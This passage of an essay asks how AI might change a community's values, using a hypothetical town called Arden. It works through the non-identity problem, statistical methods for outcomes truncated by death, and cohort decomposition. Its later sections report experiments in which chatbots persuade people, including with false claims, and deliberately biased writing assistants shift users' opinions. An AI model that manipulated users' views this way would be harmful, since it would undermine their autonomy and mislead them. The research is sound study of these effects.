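Arden has one mayor in each world, so it is obvious whom to compare, but it has thousands of residents, and it is not obvious how to pair them. James Fishkin, whose proposal Herstein describes, would compare a living member of a group with a different person who would have belonged to the group if history had gone differently. But he needs some way to choose that person.

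Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, derives a way of matching them from Parfit's No-Difference View. He imagines that one person is born at a time and writes a possible future as

$$w = ((u_1, p_1), (u_2, p_2), (u_3, p_3), \dots),$$

where $p_i$ is the person born at time $t_i$ and $u_i$ is how well that person's whole life goes. A second future contains different people, $p'_1, p'_2, p'_3$ and so on. The derivation has three steps:

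1. By the No-Difference View, it makes no moral difference whether a choice affects who exists.
2. If the choice had not affected who exists, $p_i$ and $p'_i$ would have been the same person.
3. So in our moral thinking we can treat $p_i$ and $p'_i$ as if they were the same person.

The result is a *de dicto* comparison between "the person born at time $t_i$" in one future and "the person born at time $t_i$" in the other. Jonsson wants it for futures that never end, where adding up everyone's wellbeing may give an infinite total on both sides. In his version of Parfit's Depletion case, everyone scores 2 if the community conserves its resources. If it depletes them, the first two people score 3 and everyone after them scores 1:

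$$\text{Conservation: } 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, \dots \qquad \text{Depletion: } 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, \dots$$

Whoever is born third scores 2 under Conservation and 1 under Depletion, and the same is true of whoever is born fourth, fifth and so on. We can therefore say that Conservation is better, even though no particular person does better under it.

Applied to Arden, this pairs Mira with Leo, a boy born at the same moment in the no-AI world. Suppose we score how much each resident cares about privacy, and write $v_i$ for the score of the actual resident and $v'_i$ for the score of his or her counterpart. If there are $n$ pairs, the average difference is

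$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - v'_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v'_i.$$

The right-hand side is just the difference between the two towns' averages, and it stays the same however we pair people. So in a finite town of the same size in both worlds, pairing adds nothing to a comparison of averages. It does affect finer claims, as a town with three children illustrates:

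| Year of birth | Score in the actual world | Score in the no-AI world |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 5 |
| 2031 | 5 | 8 |
| 2032 | 8 | 2 |

The two towns have exactly the same spread of values. If we pair the children by year of birth, two of Arden's three care less about privacy than their counterparts. If we pair them by score, from lowest to highest, none of them does. So a critic who said that most of Arden's children care less than they would have done would only be describing the result of the pairing he chose, which tells us nothing about the children themselves.

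Jonsson only needs the difference between counterparts to be morally irrelevant, and does not claim that they resemble each other. David Lewis, who used counterparts to analyse statements such as "I could have been a historian", required the historian in another possible world to be suitably similar to me. Jonsson also admits that his case is idealised. If two people were born at once, or one person were born a second earlier in one of the futures, he would need a looser way of matching them.

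In a thought experiment that Jonsson takes from Amanda Askell, a freezer holds fertilized eggs that could grow into the same people in whatever order someone incubates them. If the order differs between two futures, pairing people by time of birth can compare a child with somebody else, even though she exists in both. Jonsson is willing to accept this because he thinks what matters is how well people live, not who they are. But who they are does matter for a claim about whether AI changed someone's mind.

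His defence of the pairing also relies on an assumption that fits wellbeing better than values. He says that we affect future people mainly through their living conditions, and that although we can't know whether they will prefer coffee to tea, we can expect them to share our preferences about things like resources and disease. But the dispute about Arden concerns a preference the two populations don't share. If Leo would hate to live in a town that shares health records and Mira is happy there, we can't assume that her world is worse for "the person born in 2030".

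The No-Difference View helps the critic only if he can first show that indifference to privacy is bad. The indifference would then be equally bad whether the same people grew up with it or were replaced by others who had it.

The No-Difference View also doesn't require us to judge a replacement as we would a deception, because the two differ in more than who exists. We can object when a chatbot lies to Tomas, but if Mira is born instead of Leo and nobody lies to her, there is no lie to object to.

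### For whom the change is bad

Someone who thinks that only individuals matter could accept all these comparisons and still ask for whom it is bad that Arden has changed. Herstein thinks that groups have interests, but that those interests matter morally only because of what happens to individuals. On this view, a historic wrong that harms a group but none of its members is bad for no one. He says Native Americans might be worse off *de dicto* because of past crimes against them, even though no living individual is worse off *de re*. Heyd similarly thinks that when we talk about a group's quality of life, we are usually generalising about its members or taking an average.

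Charles Taylor rejects the demand for an affected individual. According to Herstein, he holds that certain social goods have value apart from anyone's wellbeing. A town where people respect each other's privacy might be such a good. The critic can also reject the demand by appealing to Parfit's impersonal principle.

Herstein himself tries to meet it with what he calls constitutive harm. Applied to Mira, the argument runs as follows:

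1. Some attachments, for instance to a people or a family, are part of who a person is.
2. If Mira is attached to Arden in this way, its interests are among her own, and a harm to Arden is a harm to her.
3. The benefits she gets from existing go to a person who is already harmed in this way, so they can't cancel the harm.
4. So an event can harm Mira through Arden even if she would never have existed without it.

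The third step is crucial. The comparative account of harm adds up everything an event does for someone, good and bad. Herstein thinks this treats her interests as possessions that she could lose and still be the same person, an idea he takes from Michael Sandel's criticism of the "unencumbered self". Some interests are not like that. He mentions Germans born after the war who feel ashamed of the Holocaust, and Jews of the same generation who feel sorrow and victimhood. Telling such people that they have benefited overall, because they would not exist if history had gone differently, misses something about their relation to their own people.

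This seems right about the kind of loss he has in mind, but Arden's case is harder. Mira may be attached to Arden as the open town it has become. If so, Heyd's second objection applies, and it is unclear why the change would be bad for her. Herstein recognises that what it means to belong to a group can change a great deal. Being German, for example, meant something very different in 1910, 1933 and 1989. He also says that if a group has changed so that a past wrong no longer harms it, present members have no claim. His account would fit someone born in 2060 who reads about the old Arden, identifies with it and mourns it. But it also requires that the loss of concern for privacy was bad for Arden, and constitutive harm can't establish that.

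Another answer to the individualist is that we may have duties to people already alive that require us to do much of what we would owe to future people if we could owe them anything. Similarly, a boy who has promised each of his parents that he will do his homework has two sufficient reasons to do it, and we can cite one even if we can't explain the other.

One such duty concerns the choice to raise a child who has a good chance of a flourishing life. Most people have a strong interest in having this choice, whether or not they ever want children. If a policy adopted today takes the choice away from people born in 2100, their lives will lack something important. Their parents will therefore have been unable to raise children with a good chance of a fully flourishing life. The same will be true of their grandparents and of each earlier generation, back to the children who are alive when adults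 adopt the policy. Those children exist whatever the adults decide, so the policy can harm them even on the comparative account.

The harm probably would not persist over such a long time. A misfortune in 2100 may matter a lot to the people who suffer it but hardly at all to a child in 2026, whose interest in it passes through several generations. Large benefits to living people could easily outweigh so small a loss. The argument also applies only if Arden takes a real option away from parents. For now, they can still bring up a child to guard her records. They would lose that option if the clinic, the school and every employer refused to deal with anyone who kept her records private.

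Tomas's case is a more direct answer to the critic. Suppose AI has never changed anyone's mind in Arden and has only changed who is born there. By 2050 the new majority sees no point in the old bylaw and repeals it, and the clinic passes Tomas's records to his insurer. In the no-AI world, his records would have stayed private. The membership effect has made him worse off, on the comparative account and *de re*, although AI never influenced anyone's values.

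That is a harm to Tomas, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted Arden's values. He would have suffered the same loss if a thousand easy-going people had moved to the town from the next valley and voted against the bylaw.

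## Separating changed minds from changed membership in population data

Suppose that in 2050 a smaller share of Arden's residents prize privacy than would have without AI. AI may have changed people's minds, changed who lives there, or both. Statisticians have a way of describing this problem in medical trials, where a treatment can also change which patients remain to answer questions.

### People with only one outcome

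We write $Y(1)$ for how much a person cares about privacy in the world with AI, and $Y(0)$ for how much she would care in the no-AI world. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect of AI on her is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. A survey can record Tomas's $Y(1)$, but we can't observe his $Y(0)$ and have to estimate it, perhaps from what he said before he began using AI. Mira has no $Y(0)$ to estimate, because she doesn't exist in the no-AI world.

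*Causal Inference* (2017) describes the same difficulty in a trial that measures patients' quality of life. A patient who dies before the follow-up has no quality of life to measure. Similarly, in a study of how job training affects wages, people without a job have no hourly wage. Statisticians call both outcomes "truncated by death", even though the second involves no death. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes truncation from censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it. If Tomas loses his questionnaire, his answer is censored, and an interviewer could still get it by asking him again.

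Comparing only the survivors can mislead when a treatment affects who survives. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* illustrates this with an imaginary trial of knee surgery in which the operation raises the risk of dying. To use invented numbers, suppose each group has 100 patients, half with pain of 8 out of 10 and half with pain of 4, so the average is 6. The surgery relieves nobody's pain but kills 20 of the patients with the worst pain. The 80 survivors average 5.5, so the surgery seems to help, but the average fell only because the group's membership changed.

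*Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) sorts patients into four groups, following the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin. Each has a counterpart here:

| Patients in a trial | People in the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Always-survivors, alive with or without the treatment | Common people, such as Tomas |
| Protected, alive only with the treatment | AI-dependent people, such as Mira |
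| Harmed, alive only without it | People who exist only in the no-AI world, such as Leo |
| Never-survivors, dead either way | People who exist in neither world |

The names "protected" and "harmed" suit patients because they were alive when the trial began. Using those names for Mira and Leo would assume the answer to the question at issue. The last group also differs, since never-survivors are real patients, whereas the group of people who exist in neither world has no members and so affects neither town's average.

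Only the first group has both outcomes, so the average effect of AI on individuals is

$$E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{exists in both worlds}\,].$$

According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), Robins proposed estimating this kind of effect in 1986. Frangakis and Rubin introduced their general framework in 2002, and in 2003 Zhang and Rubin worked out how far trial data can narrow down the effect.

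In a trial, nobody knows exactly which patients are always-survivors, because a woman who lived through surgery might have died without it. The equivalent group is easier to identify in Arden, since anyone conceived before AI became widespread exists in both worlds. But comparing the two worlds is much harder than comparing the groups in a trial, because there is no Arden without AI to survey as a control.

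The first group also changes over time. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns that in a long study the always-survivors at one follow-up may not be the same people as at the next. By 2090, the common people left in Arden will be those who were very young when AI spread. If AI seems to have changed common people less in 2090 than in 2040, the reason could be that the people it changed most have died. (Strictly, a comparison in 2090 needs people who would still be alive in both worlds, since AI might lengthen some lives and shorten others.)

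### Splitting the difference between two towns

We can now split the difference between the two Ardens. Suppose both have the same number of residents, and a share $a$ of them are common people. Write $C_1$ for the share of common people who prize privacy with AI and $C_0$ for the share who would without it. Write $D$ for the share of AI-dependent people who prize privacy, and $R$ for the share among the people who would have lived instead. The two towns' averages are

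$$\text{with AI: } aC_1 + (1-a)D \qquad \text{without AI: } aC_0 + (1-a)R.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{total difference} = a(C_1 - C_0) + (1-a)(D - R).$$

The first part is a change in particular people, and the second is a difference between two sets of people with no members in common. If the towns differed in size, the people common to both would make up a different share of each, and we would need a separate value of $a$ for each town.

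Take $a = 0.7$, which is plausible for 2050 if at most about 35% of people then alive were conceived after ChatGPT's release. The other numbers are invented:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AI-dependent people | 0.40 | – |
| The people who would have lived instead | – | 0.58 |
| Whole town | 0.470 | 0.594 |

The total difference is −0.124, or −12.4 percentage points. People common to both populations account for $0.7 \times (0.50 - 0.60) = -0.070$, and the rest of the town accounts for $0.3 \times (0.40 - 0.58) = -0.054$.

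It would be a mistake to call the whole −0.054 a membership effect. AI-dependent people have had tutors, feeds and chatbots all their lives, which may be why so few of them prize privacy. Suppose 0.55 of them would have prized it if they had grown up with little contact with AI. Then the second part splits again:

$$0.3 \times (0.40 - 0.55) = -0.045 \quad \text{from influence after birth}$$

$$0.3 \times (0.55 - 0.58) = -0.009 \quad \text{from membership}$$

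The first line compares AI-dependent people with themselves, so the non-identity problem does not affect it. In this example, AI's influence on people who already existed explains 0.115 of the 0.124, and differences in who was born explain very little.

Now suppose everyone who was alive when AI spread has died, so $a = 0$, while the other numbers stay the same. The first part of the formula is then zero, and the total difference is $0.40 - 0.58 = -0.18$. No resident has an outcome in both worlds, so we can't say that any resident cares less about privacy than she would have in the no-AI world. But −0.15 of the difference still comes from influence after birth, and only −0.03 from membership.

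If AI only changes which sperm cell reaches the egg, the membership effect should be small, because the change doesn't favour children with any particular attitude to privacy and the differences between individual children would mostly cancel out. In a town of 10,000 where 3,000 people are AI-dependent, luck alone would typically leave a gap of about one percentage point between those 3,000 and the people they replaced. For 30 million AI-dependent people, the gap would be about a hundredth of a point. A large membership effect would require AI to change which kinds of people become parents. For example, dating apps might work best for people who like to post about their lives, and their children might take after them.

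### What no survey could show

Most of the numbers in the example are out of a survey's reach:

| Quantity | Invented value | Could anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common share, $a$ | 0.7 | Birth statistics give only a minimum |
| Common people with AI | 0.50 | Yes, by asking people conceived before AI spread |
| Common people without AI | 0.60 | No, though older surveys give some idea |
| AI-dependent people with AI | 0.40 | Roughly, since nobody can say exactly who they are |
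| AI-dependent people with little AI | 0.55 | Not directly, though similar children raised with little AI would be a guide |
| The people who would have lived instead | 0.58 | Never |

Both towns' average concern for privacy would not be enough to show how AI changed the views of the common people. Suppose we knew that 47.0% of residents prized privacy in the town with AI and 59.4% in the town without it, and that 70% of each town's residents were common, but not which ones. In the town with AI, 24% of the common people would prize privacy if every AI-dependent resident did, and 67% would if none did. The same calculation for the town without AI gives a range from 42% to 85%. So AI could have lowered concern for privacy among the common people by as much as 61 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25.

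Zhang and Rubin's bounds rest on this kind of reasoning. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) mentions an assumption that statisticians sometimes add, monotonicity of survival. In a medical trial, it usually means that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Here it would mean that AI never prevents anyone from existing. That is false if the two towns are the same size and Mira is in only one of them, because someone like Leo must be missing from her town.

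The figure of 0.55 has a further problem. A child in Arden who has little contact with AI grows up among adults who use it every day, while Leo grows up among adults who have never used it. If Leo's generation cares slightly more about privacy, the reason might be their surroundings, in which case the −0.009 would include some influence from AI. To isolate the membership effect, we would have to compare both sets of children in identical surroundings, which we cannot do because Leo does not exist in our world.

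### Generations and changed minds

Demographers have long made a similar distinction when comparing one society at two dates. Ryder (1985, first published 1965), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, described how a society outlives its members through "demographic metabolism", above all the yearly arrival of a new birth cohort, the people born at about the same time. Opinion can therefore shift even if no adult changes their mind. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, complained that many discussions ignore the possibility that public opinion changes "because publics change". He used the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, to separate the effects of population turnover and individual change on attitudes to gender roles from 1972 to 1988. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, turnover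 steadily and individual change erratically.

Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, gives a worked example with GSS data on support for laws against interracial marriage. His method divides each change in the average into three parts:

- **Composition:** old cohorts die out, new ones arrive, and the others grow or shrink as a share of the population.
- **Change within cohorts:** people born at the same time answer differently, on average, than their cohort did before.
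- **Interaction:** the remainder, which arises when a cohort's size and its views change together.

Support fell from 36.7% in the early 1970s to 16.4% in the early 1990s. His results for the five-year steps add up to 11.4 points of the fall from composition and 9.1 from change within cohorts, with a small interaction in the other direction. The balance varied a great deal between steps. Change within cohorts contributed more than composition between the early and late 1970s, but composition accounted for almost all of the change in the next step.

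The average opinion in a cohort can change without anyone changing their mind. If opponents of interracial marriage died younger than other people their age, their cohort would have become more tolerant, so the method has to assume that this didn't happen. It is also hard to tell why a cohort changed. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* explains that a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth. Any two of these determine the third, so the data alone cannot fully separate the effects of growing older, living through particular events and belonging to a particular generation.

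Panel surveys, which question the same people several times, give better evidence about individuals. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from GSS panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Each panel questioned people three times over four years. If people update their views and keep the new ones, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does. If they have settled views and merely wobble, the first and second answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

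$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\phi y_2 + (1-\phi) y_1],$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's three answers. A value of 0.5 for $\phi$ suggests settled views, and values nearer 1 suggest lasting change.

About 40% of the measures showed no evidence of lasting change, and most estimates of $\phi$ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. Random variation alone would lead about 129 of them to repeat the new answer at the third, and 147 did. That leaves evidence of lasting change for about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. There were clearer signs that adults had changed their minds about gay rights.

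*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analysed the same measures with a different method and treated each panel separately. Of 536 cases, 71% fitted a model of settled views better, 16% fitted a model of lasting change better, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three measures showed lasting change in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

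Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, found strong evidence that people change in lasting ways throughout their lives, and disagreed that such change is rare in adults. He used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. Four years may be too short to detect these changes, and they were small compared with the stable differences between people.

In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. By their account, the people in Lersch's data moved by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They argue that researchers have spent too long asking whether adults change and should ask how much they change. In their own analysis of 609 measures from seven surveys, change was common but generally small.

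Two recent studies give reasons not to treat a generation as uniform. *Rising Educational Divides in Attitudes* (Kratz, 2025) uses German panel data on concern about immigration to show that attitudes can polarize both as people age and from one cohort to the next, and that polarization across cohorts can hide polarization with age. *Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) examines white Americans' attitudes to the police around the killing of George Floyd in 2020, and argues that major events divide people within cohorts as much as they divide cohorts from one another. A single average for Mira's generation could therefore hide two groups that AI had pushed in opposite directions.

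These findings don't show that AI leaves adults' values unchanged. The GSS panels ended years before ChatGPT was released. Kiley and Vaisey also point out that their 2020 method misses any shift that moves everyone the same way, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs it. If every resident of Arden came to care slightly less about privacy, $\phi$ could stay at 0.5. Their 2021 method can detect changes in the average, and most measures showed little sign of any over four years, but nothing like the sudden arrival of chatbots happened in those years.

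### Why a new generation is not a membership effect

Cohort replacement and the membership effect both change a society's values by changing its members, but they involve different comparisons. Cohort replacement compares Mira's generation with her grandfather's, while the membership effect compares Mira's generation with Leo's. Tomas's generation will die and a younger one will take its place in either world. New generations may also differ from old ones because of how they grew up. Which particular people were conceived does not explain why young Americans in the 1990s rejected bans on interracial marriage.

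Suppose AI had no effect on births in Arden, so the same children are born in both worlds. In 2030, 60% of adults value privacy. By 2060, 30% of them have died and an equal number of young adults have taken their place. None of the older residents has changed her mind. Only 40% of the young adults value privacy, because AI tutors taught them not to worry about it. Without those tutors, 58% would have valued it. The share of the town's adults who value privacy falls from 60% to 54%.

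The membership effect is zero because the same people exist with and without AI. Without AI, the average would have been 59.4%, so the tutors account for 5.4 of the six points. A demographer would still attribute all six points to cohort replacement and none to change within cohorts.

If Kiley and Vaisey are right that many views settle before adulthood, AI may influence values most during those early years. The GSS interviews only adults, so it would first survey Mira's generation after their tutors had influenced them, and that influence would appear in the data as population turnover rather than as people changing their minds.

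Now suppose the tutors taught nothing about privacy, but AI had brought together unusually easy-going couples, whose children would have been just as relaxed about their records whatever their schooling. The surveys would again show 60% in 2030 and 54% in 2060, with the older residents unchanged, but the difference from the no-AI world would be a membership effect. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how the same children would have turned out with different tutors.

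## What experiments on living people show about AI and values

An experiment could show how the same children would turn out with different tutors. In 2036, for example, researchers could recruit 400 six-year-olds in Arden, including Mira, and toss a coin for each child. Children who get heads would have a tutor that includes lessons playing down privacy, and the others would have the same tutor without those lessons. Mira exists however her coin lands, so the non-identity problem does not arise. Researchers can observe how she turns out with only one version of the tutor, but because chance decides which version each child gets, each group's average is a fair estimate of how the other group would have turned out with that version.

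This works even if all 400 children owe their existence to AI, because the coin toss comes after their births. The coin toss can still affect who stays in the study, and dropouts could change a group's average, as the deaths did in the imaginary trial of knee surgery. But researchers can count the dropouts in each group and recalculate the results under pessimistic assumptions about who they were.

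Researchers have mostly run experiments on adults. They have studied chatbots that argue for a position, software that helps people write, and the algorithms that select what people see on social media.

### Chatbots that argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Language models tried to persuade participants on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

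*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants chatted by text about one of ten policies without being told whether their partner was a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7.

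AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In September 2026 the team surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

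One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every day. Ten conversations on the same issue could leave a shift of 19 points if their effects added up, or still only 1.9 points if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. The team lists this as a question for future research. The total shift also depends on whether the chatbots all argue for the same side.

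### Help with writing

An AI writing assistant can influence people who only want help with a paragraph. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

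A later paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and felons' voting rights, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

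*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with such an assistant spend less time searching their own memories for ideas and more time evaluating the assistant's. For example, someone who might have remembered a friend's stolen records instead considers whether a suggested sentence about convenience sounds right.

The researchers biased these assistants deliberately, so the experiments show that a company could use a writing assistant to shift opinions, but not how far ordinary assistants already do. The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so the results are little evidence of how long the shift lasts.

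### Feeds

Experiments on social media feeds have lasted longer and found smaller effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

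Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarization).

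Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may have had different effects because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after switching it off. The difference may also reflect who was in each group. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits but could not rule out the influence of unrecorded ones.

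If their main explanation is right, it helps account for earlier null results. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram that showed people less content from like-minded sources, or fewer reshared posts, without reducing polarization. In another experiment on the same platforms, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But these people had already used the algorithm, perhaps for years, so turning it off for a few months would not show what they would have believed if they had never used it.

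Other researchers have changed the ranking instead of turning it off. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to the usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, one of which favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

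On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. This change is small, but the average gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The team found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. An experiment by Piccardi and others, which Stray and colleagues cite, changed people's feeds on X for only ten days and reduced the gap by 2.1 points.

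### From opinions to values

Nearly all these results concern opinions about particular issues, which are narrower than values. Rahman and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as goals that a person applies across many situations and ranks against one another. Privacy is a value for Mira in this sense if she gives it weight when she chooses a doctor, a phone and a place to live.

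Opinions can change while values stay the same. A chatbot might persuade Tomas to let the clinic share his records by telling him that nobody can trace them back to him. His opinion about the clinic would change, but he would value privacy as much as before. Much of the persuasion in the conversation experiments may have worked this way, since the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims.

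Of the experiments above and the two on chatbots and values mentioned at the start, only Rahman and colleagues' used a standard values questionnaire. The study that followed 53 people for two weeks has "moral values" in its title, but Rahman and colleagues describe its main result as a change in moral judgements, which they distinguish from the priorities that may lie behind them.

The questionnaire describes people with different priorities and asks participants to rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 to 6. The team subtracted each participant's average rating from their individual ratings to show how much each value mattered to that person relative to their other values. They compared personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social values, such as tradition and concern for others.

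Participants answered part of the questionnaire after each of three dilemmas and used AI only for the second. Although the chatbots were instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any value, people who talked to one shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than people who read a fixed text. After the third dilemma, the differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The session took about half an hour, so the shift largely faded within minutes.

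Participants mainly gave more weight to their own success and did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of spending longer on the dilemma.

Changes in values can last longer than this. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, for instance by asking them to think about reasons for a named value. The effects were small to medium, and researchers could still detect the effect of one 30-minute exercise four weeks later. Years of lessons from a tutor may well have a larger effect, but we can't infer how large from a half-hour experiment on adults.

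### Control groups that live with AI

A critic who wants to know what AI has done to Tomas would find these experiments a poor substitute for the no-AI world. Their control groups lived in a world full of AI, and some participants in those groups used it during the experiment.

| Experiment | What the comparison group did | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Had no persuasive conversation | One month later |
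| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Chatted with AI about another topic | 5 to 10 months later |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote without AI | After the writing task |
| Rahman and colleagues | Read a text written by AI | After the next task |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Kept the feed they already used | About seven weeks after the start |
| Stray and colleagues | Used the platforms' usual algorithms | Near the end of a six-month experiment |

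Even someone who never uses AI can't avoid its effects on other people. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people write with AI, and AI-assisted writing is already common in politics, law and universities. Similarly, a social media user with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards.

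We can write $Y(s, w)$ for how much a person would care about privacy. Here $s$ is 1 if he uses the system that an experiment tests and 0 if he doesn't, and $w$ is 1 in a society with AI and 0 in the no-AI world. (Living in a society with AI includes using other AI systems.) The full effect of AI on Tomas has two parts:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = [\,Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\,] + [\,Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\,].$$

An experiment that assigns individuals to use or not use an AI system estimates the average of the first part, the effect of using that system. It does not estimate the second part, the effect of living in a society with AI without using the system.

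The omission could make AI's influence look smaller or larger than it is. Say Tomas's concern for privacy is 40 out of 100, would be 42 if he stopped using his chatbot, and would be 70 in the no-AI world. The experiment would measure a fall of 2 points when the full effect was a fall of 30. But if AI had also alarmed his neighbours into campaigning for privacy, his concern might be 40 now, 50 without the chatbot and 45 in the no-AI world. The experiment would then measure a fall of 10 when the full effect was a fall of 5.

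For Mira, $Y(0,0)$ does not exist, so the full effect and the second part are undefined. The first part is defined, and an experiment on her tutor could measure it just as well for children like her as for anyone else.

Children are largely missing from this research. Both Hackenburg teams, Rahman and colleagues, and Stray and colleagues studied only adults, although AI may influence values most in childhood. We can't assume that a six-year-old would respond to an AI tutor as a 40-year-old responds to a chatbot, or that her response would fade as quickly as an adult's would if the lessons continued every week.

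The experiments also measure how much people changed, not whether anything distorted their values, which may depend on how the change came about. In the 2026 conversation experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The proportion of a persuader's statements that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied. So a shift could look the same in the results whether facts or falsehoods produced it.

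Researchers could learn more by adding a version of Christman's test. They could tell participants exactly which claims were false, or how they had biased the assistant, and then ask for their opinions again. If people returned to their old views, that would suggest they rejected the influence once they understood it. According to Particle.news, warnings about possible bias did little to reduce the effect of the writing assistants. But people learn much less from such a warning than Mira would learn from the company's emails.

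### Assigning whole schools or towns

Experiments could measure more of AI's influence by assigning groups instead of individuals. If Mira is the only child whose tutor plays down privacy, her friends may still keep secrets and expect her to keep them too. If every child in the school has the same tutor, that expectation may disappear. A trial that assigned 20 schools to the tutor and 20 to ordinary lessons would include this effect. Assigning pupils within one school would miss it, and might also underestimate the tutor's influence because pupils in the two groups would talk to each other.

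The same applies to feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the earlier Facebook and Instagram research could not capture how an algorithm changes what people post. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternatives would reduce polarization more if whole platforms adopted them, partly because people would have different incentives when posting. All the experiments described above assigned individuals, so none tested this directly.

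Trials that assign whole groups need many more participants than trials that assign individuals. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each additional pupil adds less information than one from another school would. The standard correction divides the number of participants by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pupils per school and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 40 schools of 100 pupils and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the 4,000 pupils would provide about as much information as 670 pupils assigned individually.

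A trial of whole towns would come closer to the comparison the critic wants. Researchers could recruit 40 towns and pay half of them to remove AI from their schools, clinics and offices for 20 years. Like Hollin, the towns without AI would still belong to a wider society that uses it, but the trial would measure much of what an experiment on individuals leaves out.

A trial that removed AI from some towns would also bring back the non-identity problem, because within a few years it would change which children people had. Researchers could still compare the average values of children in the two sets of towns, but part of any difference might come from who was born. To learn how AI had changed particular people, they would have to follow those conceived before the trial began, including any who later moved away.

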